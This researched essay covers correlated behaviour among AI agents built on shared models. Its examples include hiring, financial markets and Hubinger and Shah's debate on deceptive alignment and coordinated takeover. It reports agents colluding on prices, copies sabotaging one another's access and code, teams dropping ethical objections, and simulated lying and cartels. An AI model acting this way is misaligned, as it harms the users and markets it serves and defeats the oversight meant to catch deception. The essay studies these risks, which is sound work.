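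Anthropic's researchers also asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a self-hosting compiler (one that can translate its own source code). Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

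Such coincidences are harmless until agents need the same limited resource. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. The total reflects how aggressive each agent was as well as how alike they were. A single program could make that many requests in about 22 hours, but the strategy does much more damage when every agent adopts it.

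Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are not enough to establish it. Sellers with identical costs should also end up at the same price under fierce competition, at or near cost. To tell the two apart, we need to know how far the price stayed above cost, which Anthropic's account of the runs without a channel doesn't give. Collusion is plausible, since *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate in two other economic games when they had the opportunity,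 though the results depended on the prompt and the model. Common cause also can't explain everything, because each agent could see the others' prices on the public board and follow them.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once. The same similarity could equally have kept them all cooperating. (Whether it would help agents to defect together against their users is a question for a later section.)

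These are short reports of striking cases, and none includes a group of people for comparison. Many programmers asked for something impressive would also think of a ray tracer or a compiler. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claude. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

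### Choosing alike because it pays

Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 models and 301 Americans 12 simple requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner, and some had to differ from one. They gave each model every version of each request 50 times.

| Task | Copies of one model agree | Different models agree | People agree |
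|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match your partner | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from your partner | 27% | 9% | 4% |

The top row measures similarity by default. Agreement of 58% is more than the 50% that copies would reach by choosing evenly between two answers, while 14% is about what they would reach by choosing evenly among seven. The change from the top row to the others shows how far participants adjusted when the task rewarded it. For example, when asked for any positive number, models said "1" 5.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% when they had to match a partner.

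When the models had to give different answers, they usually looked for an obscure one in their written reasoning. That is sensible, but a copy that reasons the same way may well reach the same answer. A random choice would be safer. Two players who each pick a letter of the alphabet at random will match only 3.8% of the time. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time. So the models could have done better than 27%, but they usually didn't try to choose randomly, or didn't do it well.

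The people had different lives to draw on while the copies had identical prompts, so the researchers also tried giving each copy the age, sex, ethnicity, job and education of a human participant. This made the models more like people, but they were still significantly worse at differing. Results also varied widely between models. When they were supposed to differ, Gemma 3 27B still agreed with its copy 93% of the time, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

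Knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't reliably help. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, it made little difference on average, though models without lengthy reasoning did benefit. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that in games that require the players to act differently, this knowledge can even lead both copies to use the same rule of thumb.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) tested agents that had to choose targets simultaneously without talking. They predicted a teammate's choice with over 90% accuracy when both should pick the same target, but only about 30% when they had to divide the targets. The paper suggests that an agent predicts its copy by working out what it would do itself. If the agent then switches targets to avoid a collision, its copy does the same, and the prediction is wrong.

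Learning from experience may not separate copies either. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Symmetry Trap*, prove this for identical agents that adjust their behaviour step by step in games that reward differing. A simple case shows why. Two agents choose between A and B, and each earns 1 if they differ. One picks A with probability p and the other with probability q, so each earns on average

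p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Suppose two agents choose A with probabilities p and q, and otherwise choose B. They choose differently with probability p + q − 2pq. A small increase in p changes this probability by 1 − 2q times the increase, and a small increase in q changes it by 1 − 2p times the increase. If p and q start equal and each agent adjusts its own probability to make collisions less likely, both make the same adjustment at every step, so p and q stay equal. Both end up at 0.5 and the agents collide half the time, although they would never collide if one always chose A and the other always chose B. If p starts at 0.51 and q at 0.49, the first agent raises p and the second lowers q until they always choose differently.

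In this small game any gap eventually grows, but Karuturi and colleagues derive a threshold below which differences in architecture are too small to separate the agents. The proof concerns agents that keep learning, whereas most commercial agents' weights stay fixed between versions. The calculation also uses average payoffs. Two agents that learned from their own random plays would have different experiences, which might be enough to separate them.

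Shared information can make matters worse, because a warning that every copy reads the same way can send them all to the same place. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the value of each road depended on how many others used it, and agents received a daily broadcast. When warned, the agents avoided the less-crowded road, while people took it.

The environment can also end agents' initial agreement. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings responded to what the agents did. The agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's rules, not on the mix of models. Unlike a one-off question about cities, a real market often gives copies a reason to change their choices.

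### Shared weights, opposed goals

Copies of one model may not work together. Anthropic tested this by giving three copies incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same piece of software, held on a separate machine, but each was told to use a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each version of Claude it tested.

The copies consistently fought. On every version they soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They cut off one another's access, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code. The researchers had based the test on behaviour they had seen in real use.

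The conflicts ended differently depending on the model version. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended when one agent locked the others out, or did not end at all. In some runs, all but one agent gave up. The Mythos models often locked the others out before undoing the damage and making peace, so greater ability did not consistently lead to restraint. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language performed best, and in one of these the agent working in Rust looked for seemingly neutral criteria that would favour Rust.

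Shared weights therefore don't give agents shared goals. An agent takes its immediate goal from its instructions, and these three had instructions that they could not all carry out. The copies shared a way of pursuing goals, including a readiness to see obstruction as hostile and to respond in kind. If a firm gives two departments the same agent, the two copies could work against each other using the same methods.

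Copies with a common goal can get in one another's way too. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, a group of 80 agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 sets of changes to the shared code but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

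### When copies influence one another

So far most of the similarity has had a common cause. Once copies can read one another's messages, spread can add to it.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another with no task, topic or outside information. They ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds for each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents kept using new words but soon stopped moving to new subjects. The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten, measured as 1 minus the similarity of their text embeddings, was only 0.19. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

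None of the thirteen kinds of remedy tested reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave Microsoft's Phi-4 a vocabulary about 36 times as large, but the distance its conversations travelled fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Mixing models from different families did not reliably help. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations less alike, but only because each broke down into different nonsense. Most of these tests used three conversations per model, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

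A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in much the same way, so the narrowing doesn't depend on having several agents. Kong and colleagues suggest that models favour patterns already in their context, which makes it harder to move away from whatever a conversation has dwelt on. The different models also remained easy to tell apart and drifted in different directions on some subjects. The set-up is artificial, too. An agent at work receives new facts from customers, files and tests, and such facts might have kept these conversations from narrowing.

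But new facts help only if agents use them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The copies' different contexts should have made them more useful to one another, but in discussion they settled on what they all already knew, as human groups are known to do.

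De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, separated the effect of a model's own preference from its tendency to follow others. They simulated groups of 50 copies with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from gun control to cats and dogs. At each step one agent saw what all the others supported and chose a side. Let m be the share supporting A minus the share supporting B. The probability of choosing A closely followed

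P(A) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The model's own leaning is h, a common cause that all the copies share. The strength of conformity is β, which drives spread.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. Each such choice makes A more popular and so more attractive to the next agent, and the group settles at about 99% for A. Conformity has turned a mild shared preference into near-unanimity. But if more than about 72% of the agents start out supporting B, the group tends to settle at about 94% for B, against its members' own leaning. The B majority can last only if β is above 1 and h is smaller than

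√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a β of 2 the limit is about 0.27.

By this calculation, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the side they would not otherwise choose in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the researchers removed those agents. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference was too strong. Different models' leanings were mostly correlated, so a group that mixes models may start with much the same bias.

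De Marzo and colleagues call a group stuck in this way misaligned, but a group that switches from cats to dogs hasn't done anything its developers would reject. The agents also had no memory, gave no reasons and saw only a list of names and opinions, so they may have followed the majority more than a working agent would.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied more realistic work. They compared a single agent with a team of agents on the same model in 12 tasks where profit conflicted with ethics. In ten of these the team acted as a consultancy, with managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. In the other two it wrote software. The main ethics score for the consultancy measured how well a proposal followed Claude's constitution. (Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.)

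Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. In a shorter account of the study, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it saw this as predatory, and scored 1.0 on ethics and 0.1 on business. The team proposed finding customers in poor areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans, and scored 0.35 on ethics and 0.8 on business. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also found the teams' proposals less ethical. Outright refusals by single agents explained only about 22% of the gap.

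Giving the copies in a team different roles made them behave differently, but the way they worked together removed much of the benefit. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended to ignore them. The others then stopped emailing the agents that objected, so the objections didn't reach the final proposal. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced system for recommending news still approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

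The gap depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5 it almost disappeared in the consultancy and in a task about treating sepsis, but it was as large as before in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

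## Can shared models do harm when each one works well?

The harm from shared models described so far has mostly come from mistakes, such as two checkers missing the same forged invoice. But even a model that is more accurate than any alternative available to its users can leave them worse off if one user's decision affects what the others can get. For example, two employers can't hire the same person, and a stock falls further if all its owners sell on the same morning.

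### A better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with an algorithm available to both. The firms' own judgements are equally accurate and independent. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

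Besides assuming that rankings improve smoothly with accuracy and approach the true order, the theorem has two conditions:

- *Preference for the first position.* When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second on that list.
- *Preference for weaker competition.* A firm that hires second by its own judgement gets a better candidate, on average, if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

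Under these conditions, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever its rival does. Yet the firms would hire better people if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down all the traffic.

The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the firms' own judgement. If one firm uses it, the other does better by using its own judgement, because of the preference for the first position. The algorithm then improves until the other firm is indifferent between using it and judging independently. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as a firm that uses its own judgement against a rival with the algorithm. Because of the preference for weaker competition, that firm would do better if its rival also used its own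 judgement. Both firms are therefore worse off than if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, each firm has a definite reason to use it, but the improvement is too small to make up the loss.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. An inversion is a pair of candidates in the wrong order, and the probability of each ranking is proportional to

q^(number of inversions),

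so a smaller q means a more accurate ranking. Let q be 0.50 for the firms' own judgement and 0.46 for the algorithm. The best candidate then comes first in 57% of the firms' own rankings and 60% of the algorithm's. A firm's expected payoff, averaged over hiring first and hiring second, is as follows.

| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 0.621 | 0.614 |
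| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.638 | 0.618 |

In both columns, the firm does better with the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each gets 0.618 instead of 0.621.

The algorithm raises the expected payoff of the firm that hires first from 0.714 to 0.736, but the firm that hires second loses when both use it. If both firms use their own judgement, the first takes the best candidate with a probability of 0.571, the middle one with 0.286 and the worst with 0.143. The second firm's average payoff in those cases is 0.333, 0.762 and 0.833 respectively, or 0.527 overall. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second person on the same list, who is worth 0.5 on average however accurate the algorithm is, because the best and worst candidates are equally likely to be in second place. An independent ranking gives the second firm a better chance of finding a good candidate whom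 the first has overlooked.

The loss in this example is less than half a percent and occurs only in a narrow range. With q at 0.50 for the firms' own judgement, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if its q is between about 0.45 and 0.47. If the algorithm is less accurate than that, a firm does better judging independently when its rival uses the algorithm, and if it is more accurate, both firms gain by sharing it. The theorem guarantees that a harmful range exists, but not that it is wide or that real algorithms fall within it. The theorem also counts only the quality of the people hired, not the cost of judging them. If human recruiters at different firms share the same prejudices, their independent judgement is worth less than in the model.

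Kim and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a market of 15 firms and 30 applicants, using real résumés and human ratings of the applicants. Among the simulated markets where firms used language models, the highest-rated applicants were least likely to get jobs when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. But the firms did best when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models were more alike than models chosen at random. Accuracy seems to have mattered more than variety once the firms were not all using one model.

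### Applicants whom every firm rejects

The average quality of the people hired doesn't show who is left out. *Picking on the Same Person* introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. It measures this as

H = share of people who fail everywhere / (f₁ × f₂ × …),

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the decision-makers' separate failure rates. If two firms each reject half their applicants, independent decisions would leave 25% rejected by both. If 40% are actually rejected by both, H is 1.6.

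Human recruiters also tend to agree, but not completely. *Picking on the Same Person* cites a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treats unfairly might do better at another. If every firm used the same screening system with the same criteria, this variation would disappear. The paper notes that more than 700 companies were already using one vendor, HireVue, by 2021.

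The component-sharing hypothesis extends this concern to systems that share only some components, such as training data or a base model. The paper's finding about shared training data, mentioned earlier, came from three standard datasets for testing fairness. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss much of it.

The mixed results for shared foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) depended partly on the adaptation method. In tests with the vision model CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, linear probing consistently produced more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning. Linear probing trains only a simple final layer added to the unchanged model, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Vendors who adapt a model only by writing instructions also leave its weights unchanged, so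 their products may be closer to the linear-probing case, but these experiments didn't test instructions.

Kim and colleagues measured exclusion in a hiring simulation where up to 20 firms screened the same 60 résumés for the same job and each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model's ranking, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

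The 0.3% figure assumes that firms ignore how suitable applicants are, so the gap between it and 20% does not measure the harm done by similar models. Suppose a fifth of applicants are so unsuitable that no competent firm would interview them. Even if twenty firms judged everyone else independently, almost exactly 20% of applicants would still get no interview. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable for this reason. As with exam questions, the 20% figure includes both shared errors and shared correct judgements.

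### Can monoculture help applicants?

The simulation also counts interviews, not jobs. If 20 firms each have one place and all interview the same 15 people, at least five places will stay empty. The firms with empty places would presumably look further down their lists. Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that, once firms adjust in this way, monoculture can benefit applicants on average. About the same number of people get jobs, but those who get offers tend to get more of them, so they have more choice of where to work.

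Suppose two firms each have one job to fill, and every applicant is equally likely to prefer either firm. In a large pool, firms that judge independently will probably choose different people. Each person gets one offer, and half the time it comes from the firm they prefer. If the firms use the same model, both make their first offer to the same person, who takes the job they prefer. The other firm then hires the next person on the list, who gets their preferred firm half the time. Two people get jobs either way, but the share who get the one they prefer rises from 50% to 75%.

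Kim and colleagues, including Peng and Garg, found the same pattern with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one opening. Those who got jobs were most satisfied with their employers when all the firms used one model, and least satisfied when the firms ranked applicants at random.

A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. With random rankings, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, because each application was another chance. With one shared model, that person was about twice as likely. This helps people who don't have the time or money to send many applications.

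Despite these benefits, people whom every firm rejects remain a concern. The satisfaction measure includes only applicants who got jobs, and the simulation covers a single round of hiring. If the same model screens applicants again next year, many of the same people will probably miss out again, whereas independent firms would be more likely to reject different people each time. Monoculture can therefore benefit applicants on average and still do lasting harm to a few. How serious this is depends partly on whether the model was right that those applicants were unsuitable.

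### Crowded stocks and joint selling

In financial markets, agents can interfere with each other much faster than in hiring, because every trade affects the price for the next trader. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market where AI agents manage people's savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 large American stocks, adjusts its client's portfolio, applies an automatic risk rule and trades. Part of each view is common to all model providers, part to the clients of one provider, and part is specific to the client.

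If N agents' views have an average correlation of ρ, they are as varied as a smaller number of independent investors:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, the effective number of independent investors approaches 1/ρ. Kohli based the providers' shares on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of it, and took the similarity between models from earlier research. This gives a ρ of about 0.49, so even millions of agents are only about as varied as two independent investors. Dividing the clients among very many providers would raise the effective number only to 3.5, because the providers' views also overlap.

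Having fewer independent views in the market did not increase joint selling in the simulation. Kohli measured joint selling by the five-day fall in the whole market that the agents caused and that was exceeded only 1% of the time. When agents managed 5% of the market, this fall was about 1.4%. It changed little, and if anything became smaller, as views went from fully independent to those of a single provider. This is because the agents' views mostly concern which stocks to hold, not how much to hold in stocks overall. An agent that prefers one stock usually buys it by selling another, so shared views crowd money into some stocks and out of others.

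Joint selling came mainly from automatic rules. Half the agents reduced their holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% cut their holdings in half when a client's portfolio had fallen by more than 15%. Clients also consulted their agents more after large price movements, and the agents traded immediately. One fall in prices could therefore trigger many sales, which lowered prices further, increased volatility and triggered more sales. The table shows how both problems changed when Kohli altered one part of the simulation at a time.

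| Change | Joint selling | Crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | −1% | −1% |
| Views more specific to each client | +5% | −10% |
| Varied risk rules, slower trading and a cap on total trades | −64% | −24% |

Crowding was worse when agents acted more strongly on their views. Price distortions between stocks rose from about 3.3% to 4.5%, though joint selling did not increase. The table only partly supports Kohli's conclusion that similar models cause crowding. Views more specific to each client reduced crowding, but adding providers made almost no difference. Even among agents that acted strongly on their views, ten equal providers reduced crowding by only about 5%. The similarity between different providers' models evidently matters more here than the number of providers.

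The agents' speed also mattered. Kohli compared them with automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days. The faster agents caused about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much joint selling, though this ratio varied considerably between runs. Kohli also replayed the price movements of past crises with added agents that managed 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the slower fall of 2008, because they sold early and bought again before the market reached its lowest point.

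When Kohli made the agents on one provider's model too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. If all the providers made the same error, the market fell by more than 1.2% however the clients were divided among them. This suggests that common views can cause joint selling after all, when they make agents want to hold less in stocks overall.

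In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, show mathematically that adding more agents can't remove the risk from a model they all share. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. Kohli's simulation supports this for a fault in one provider's model, but not for joint selling when the models are working normally.

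The simulation has two important limitations. Kohli represents other investors only through their effect on prices, so nobody deliberately buys when the agents have pushed prices too low. The agents are also formulas, not language models, and their risk rules are separate from their views. In practice, a firm might let an agent choose its own risk rule, and copies of one model could well choose the same one, as 18 of Anthropic's 30 programming agents chose the same branch name. Sharing a model would then cause the agents to sell together because of their risk rules, even if their views did not lead them to.

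Experiments with language models suggest that they don't always act together. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared them with agents that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error how much reward each action brings. The agents played investors who, according to an ECB working paper (2026), had to decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. The Q-learning agents coordinated closely but were prone to extreme runs, like bank runs in which depositors all rush to withdraw. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

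*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) found that groups of agents failed on a range of models when their financial decisions depended on one another. Each agent changed the situation for those that acted later, so individually capable agents did not necessarily form a stable group. Groups were more stable if enough agents committed money early, before defensive behaviour began to reinforce itself. The problem was mainly one of spread between agents, and using different models might not have prevented it.

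### The Bank of England's assessment

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warns that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. The Bank believes advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and linking firms more closely through common technologies and providers.

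Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank's concern that many agents could respond to similar information and move deposits or investments faster than firms and regulators can react. This could happen even if every agent works as intended. Suppose a bank cuts its savings rate, and a third of its customers have agents that look for a better one. Moving the money is the right decision for each customer, but if all the agents do it within an hour, the bank could run short of cash.

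Agents on unrelated models might do exactly the same, because they have similar instructions and see the same rates. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members at a February workshop thought speed, autonomy and common dependencies could lead to correlated operational failures within and between firms, even where the underlying models differ. A regulator who counted only how many firms use each model would miss this risk.

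Other officials at the Bank have focused on trading. In June Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said such agents might also collude and threaten liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

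These warnings are about what could happen, and the committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far. Business Quarter reports that in a survey the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents that could act within set limits were in use at 46% of these firms, agents with conditional autonomy at 22%, and agents with broad autonomy at only 2%. The Bank is now studying autonomous trading with the Bank for International Settlements through Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

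## How does this differ from a single misaligned system?

The trading and hiring systems in the last section did harm while doing what their users wanted. Much of the older work on AI risk instead concerns a misaligned system, one that pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In the classic version, a single system hides a lasting goal until it is strong enough to act on it. Shared foundations make the problem different because a flaw in one agent may also be present in thousands of others.

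### Four cases

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents. Only one agent might have a harmful goal, or all of them might have the same harmful goal because they are copies of one model. The agents might instead have no lasting goal but all respond badly to the same unusual situation. Or each might occasionally go wrong for its own reasons. The table compares idealised versions of these cases, but real failures may combine them.

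| Case | Must the agents communicate? | Do early failures give warning? | Can other AIs act as a check? | Does one correction repair all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system | No, it acts alone | Perhaps not, if it can hide its goal until it is likely to succeed | Yes, if they don't share its goal and can follow what it does | Yes, though the system may resist or only appear to change |
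| Many copies with the same lasting goal | Not to share the goal; perhaps to act together, unless some event serves as a signal | Perhaps not, for the same reason, but exposing one copy exposes them all | Copies can't; differently trained models may | Yes, if retraining removes the goal and new weights replace the old ones everywhere |
| Many agents with a shared defect but no goal | No, the same situation is enough | Usually, unless the situation first arises for many agents at once | Only those without the defect | Yes for copies of one model; other developers must correct their own |
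| Agents that fail independently | No | Yes, but each failure is a warning about one agent | Yes | No |

Agents that fail independently usually give earlier warning than agents that fail together. If each of the 1,000 agents independently has a 1% chance of misbehaving on any given day, about ten will misbehave every day, and rarely more than 20. The company will almost certainly notice on the first day. Now suppose that all 1,000 misbehave together, but only in a situation that has a 1% chance of arising each day. The average is still ten a day, but there is a 74% chance that 30 days will pass without a single failure.

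The usual answer to unreliable safeguards is to have several. Dung and Mai (2025) call this defence in depth, and point out that its success depends on how correlated the safeguards' failures are. If the agent, its monitor and the judge that marks its tests all run on one model, they could fail together, like the two invoice checkers.

Faults are easier to repair when many agents share a model. A developer that finds a fault in a widely used model can retrain it once and give every customer the new version, while 1,000 unrelated faults would each need a separate repair.

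### Why advanced systems might be alike

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that people who debated AI "takeoff", the period in which AI becomes far more capable than humans, paid too much attention to its speed and too little to how similar the systems would be. He was most interested in whether they would be equally aligned. He gave five reasons to expect similarity:

- Training the first advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its owner will deploy many copies instead of training a new system for each job.
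- Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license a copy than to train a rival.
- Those that do train a rival, such as governments that distrust a foreign system, will copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is so expensive.
- Developers will use the first system to help build its successors, and will keep using similar techniques, so its alignment, good or bad, will tend to carry over.
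- Developers who take more risks will be able to afford such a system only later, when the leading systems are well ahead of theirs.

The first two reasons describe today's market for agents fairly well, since most vendors build on a few developers' models. In the post-training experiment, four Claude agents all chose the same main dataset, which shows one way the fourth could work. The fifth is harder to assess, because anyone can now download fairly capable models and retrain them.

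Hubinger drew four conclusions. Aligned and misaligned systems would rarely exist side by side, so people with aligned AIs would be unlikely to lose a struggle against misaligned ones. AIs would cooperate easily, so disasters caused by failed bargaining between them would be less likely. People would probably get no warning of "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. If the developer missed the deception, all the deployed copies could wait for a good moment and turn against people together. Finally, it would be critical to align the first advanced system before anyone deployed it, because developers could not count on learning from its mistakes.

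### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that people should always say in what respect they expect systems to be similar. He expected similar algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and thought alignment depends a good deal on fine-tuning. He did expect most systems to be similarly aligned, but because people would work to align them. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. Once a model can do every task its users need, further training mostly determines which task it does. Hubinger thought the model would either really be trying to do what people ask or have some other goal, and he did not expect training for a particular job to change that. When Shah asked whether this applied to GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, Hubinger said he had in mind systems that pursue a goal of their own fairly coherently, and that he was quite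 uncertain.

Evidence from recent models offers some support for Shah. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A developer's choice of additional training can evidently change how a model treats others, at least in one setting. But this result doesn't test Hubinger's claim, which was about systems with coherent goals of their own.

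Shah also doubted that similar systems would cooperate easily, since people are built very much alike and still fail to reach agreements. Even identical agents can have opposed interests if each one cares about its own user or its own survival, just as two people who both want the last seat on a plane are rivals. Hubinger accepted this, but expected AIs to be much more alike than people. He also thought the most dangerous bargaining would be between aligned and misaligned AIs, which he did not expect to coexist. Copies of Claude with incompatible instructions have since fought one another, as described earlier. But the objection is weaker if all the copies want the same thing for the world as a whole, because they would have less to fight over.

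Their longest dispute was about warnings. Shah listed five ways in which people might discover that AIs are deceptive:

- An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which makes it clear that more capable AIs built the same way would deceive people.
- A misaligned AI tries to deceive people, and they catch it.
- A capable, misaligned AI is about to lose its place to a new system, so it tries a plan that will probably fail.
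- A person convincingly demonstrates that an AI is misaligned.
- Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah thought similarity made only the last of these less likely, but Hubinger replied that it also made two others less likely. An attempt by many AIs at once would be less likely to fail, so people would have less chance of catching a failed one. An AI would also have less reason to gamble before it was replaced if its replacement probably had the same goal.

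Shah asked why different systems would share a misaligned goal. Hubinger answered that copies obviously would, that a misaligned system could pass its goals on to successors it helped build, and that fine-tuning would mostly preserve existing goals. Even systems trained separately might learn the same simple substitute for what their developers wanted, if the training methods were similar.

Part of the disagreement was about the word "warning". Hubinger meant obvious real-world harm caused by a deployed model, while Shah included laboratory evidence that could persuade experts. They also disagreed about gradual progress. Shah argued that if AIs improve gradually, some will deceive people clumsily before any can do it well. Another participant compared the situation to a mutiny. Mutinous sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain may get no warning even though the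 plot grew gradually.

Shah agreed that people might never see a failed attempt to take over the world, but he expected lesser warnings. Assuming that progress is gradual and that nobody has solved the problem in the meantime, he gave these probabilities:

| Type of warning | Shah's probability |
|---|---|
| Deception that does minor damage, mostly to trust | 95% |
| Something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement | 90% |
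| Major damage that would be huge news | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

Shah's forecast of lesser warnings looks right so far. Researchers have produced many laboratory demonstrations, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test (described in the next section). But these warnings mainly concern agents that misbehave in particular situations. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system with a lasting hidden goal would also reveal that goal early, which was Hubinger's main concern.

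### Failures that set off other failures

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how many systems might fail together without a shared plan. Training keeps whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because doing good work is a way to gain influence. Developers therefore can't easily tell it apart from a system that simply does its job. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems.

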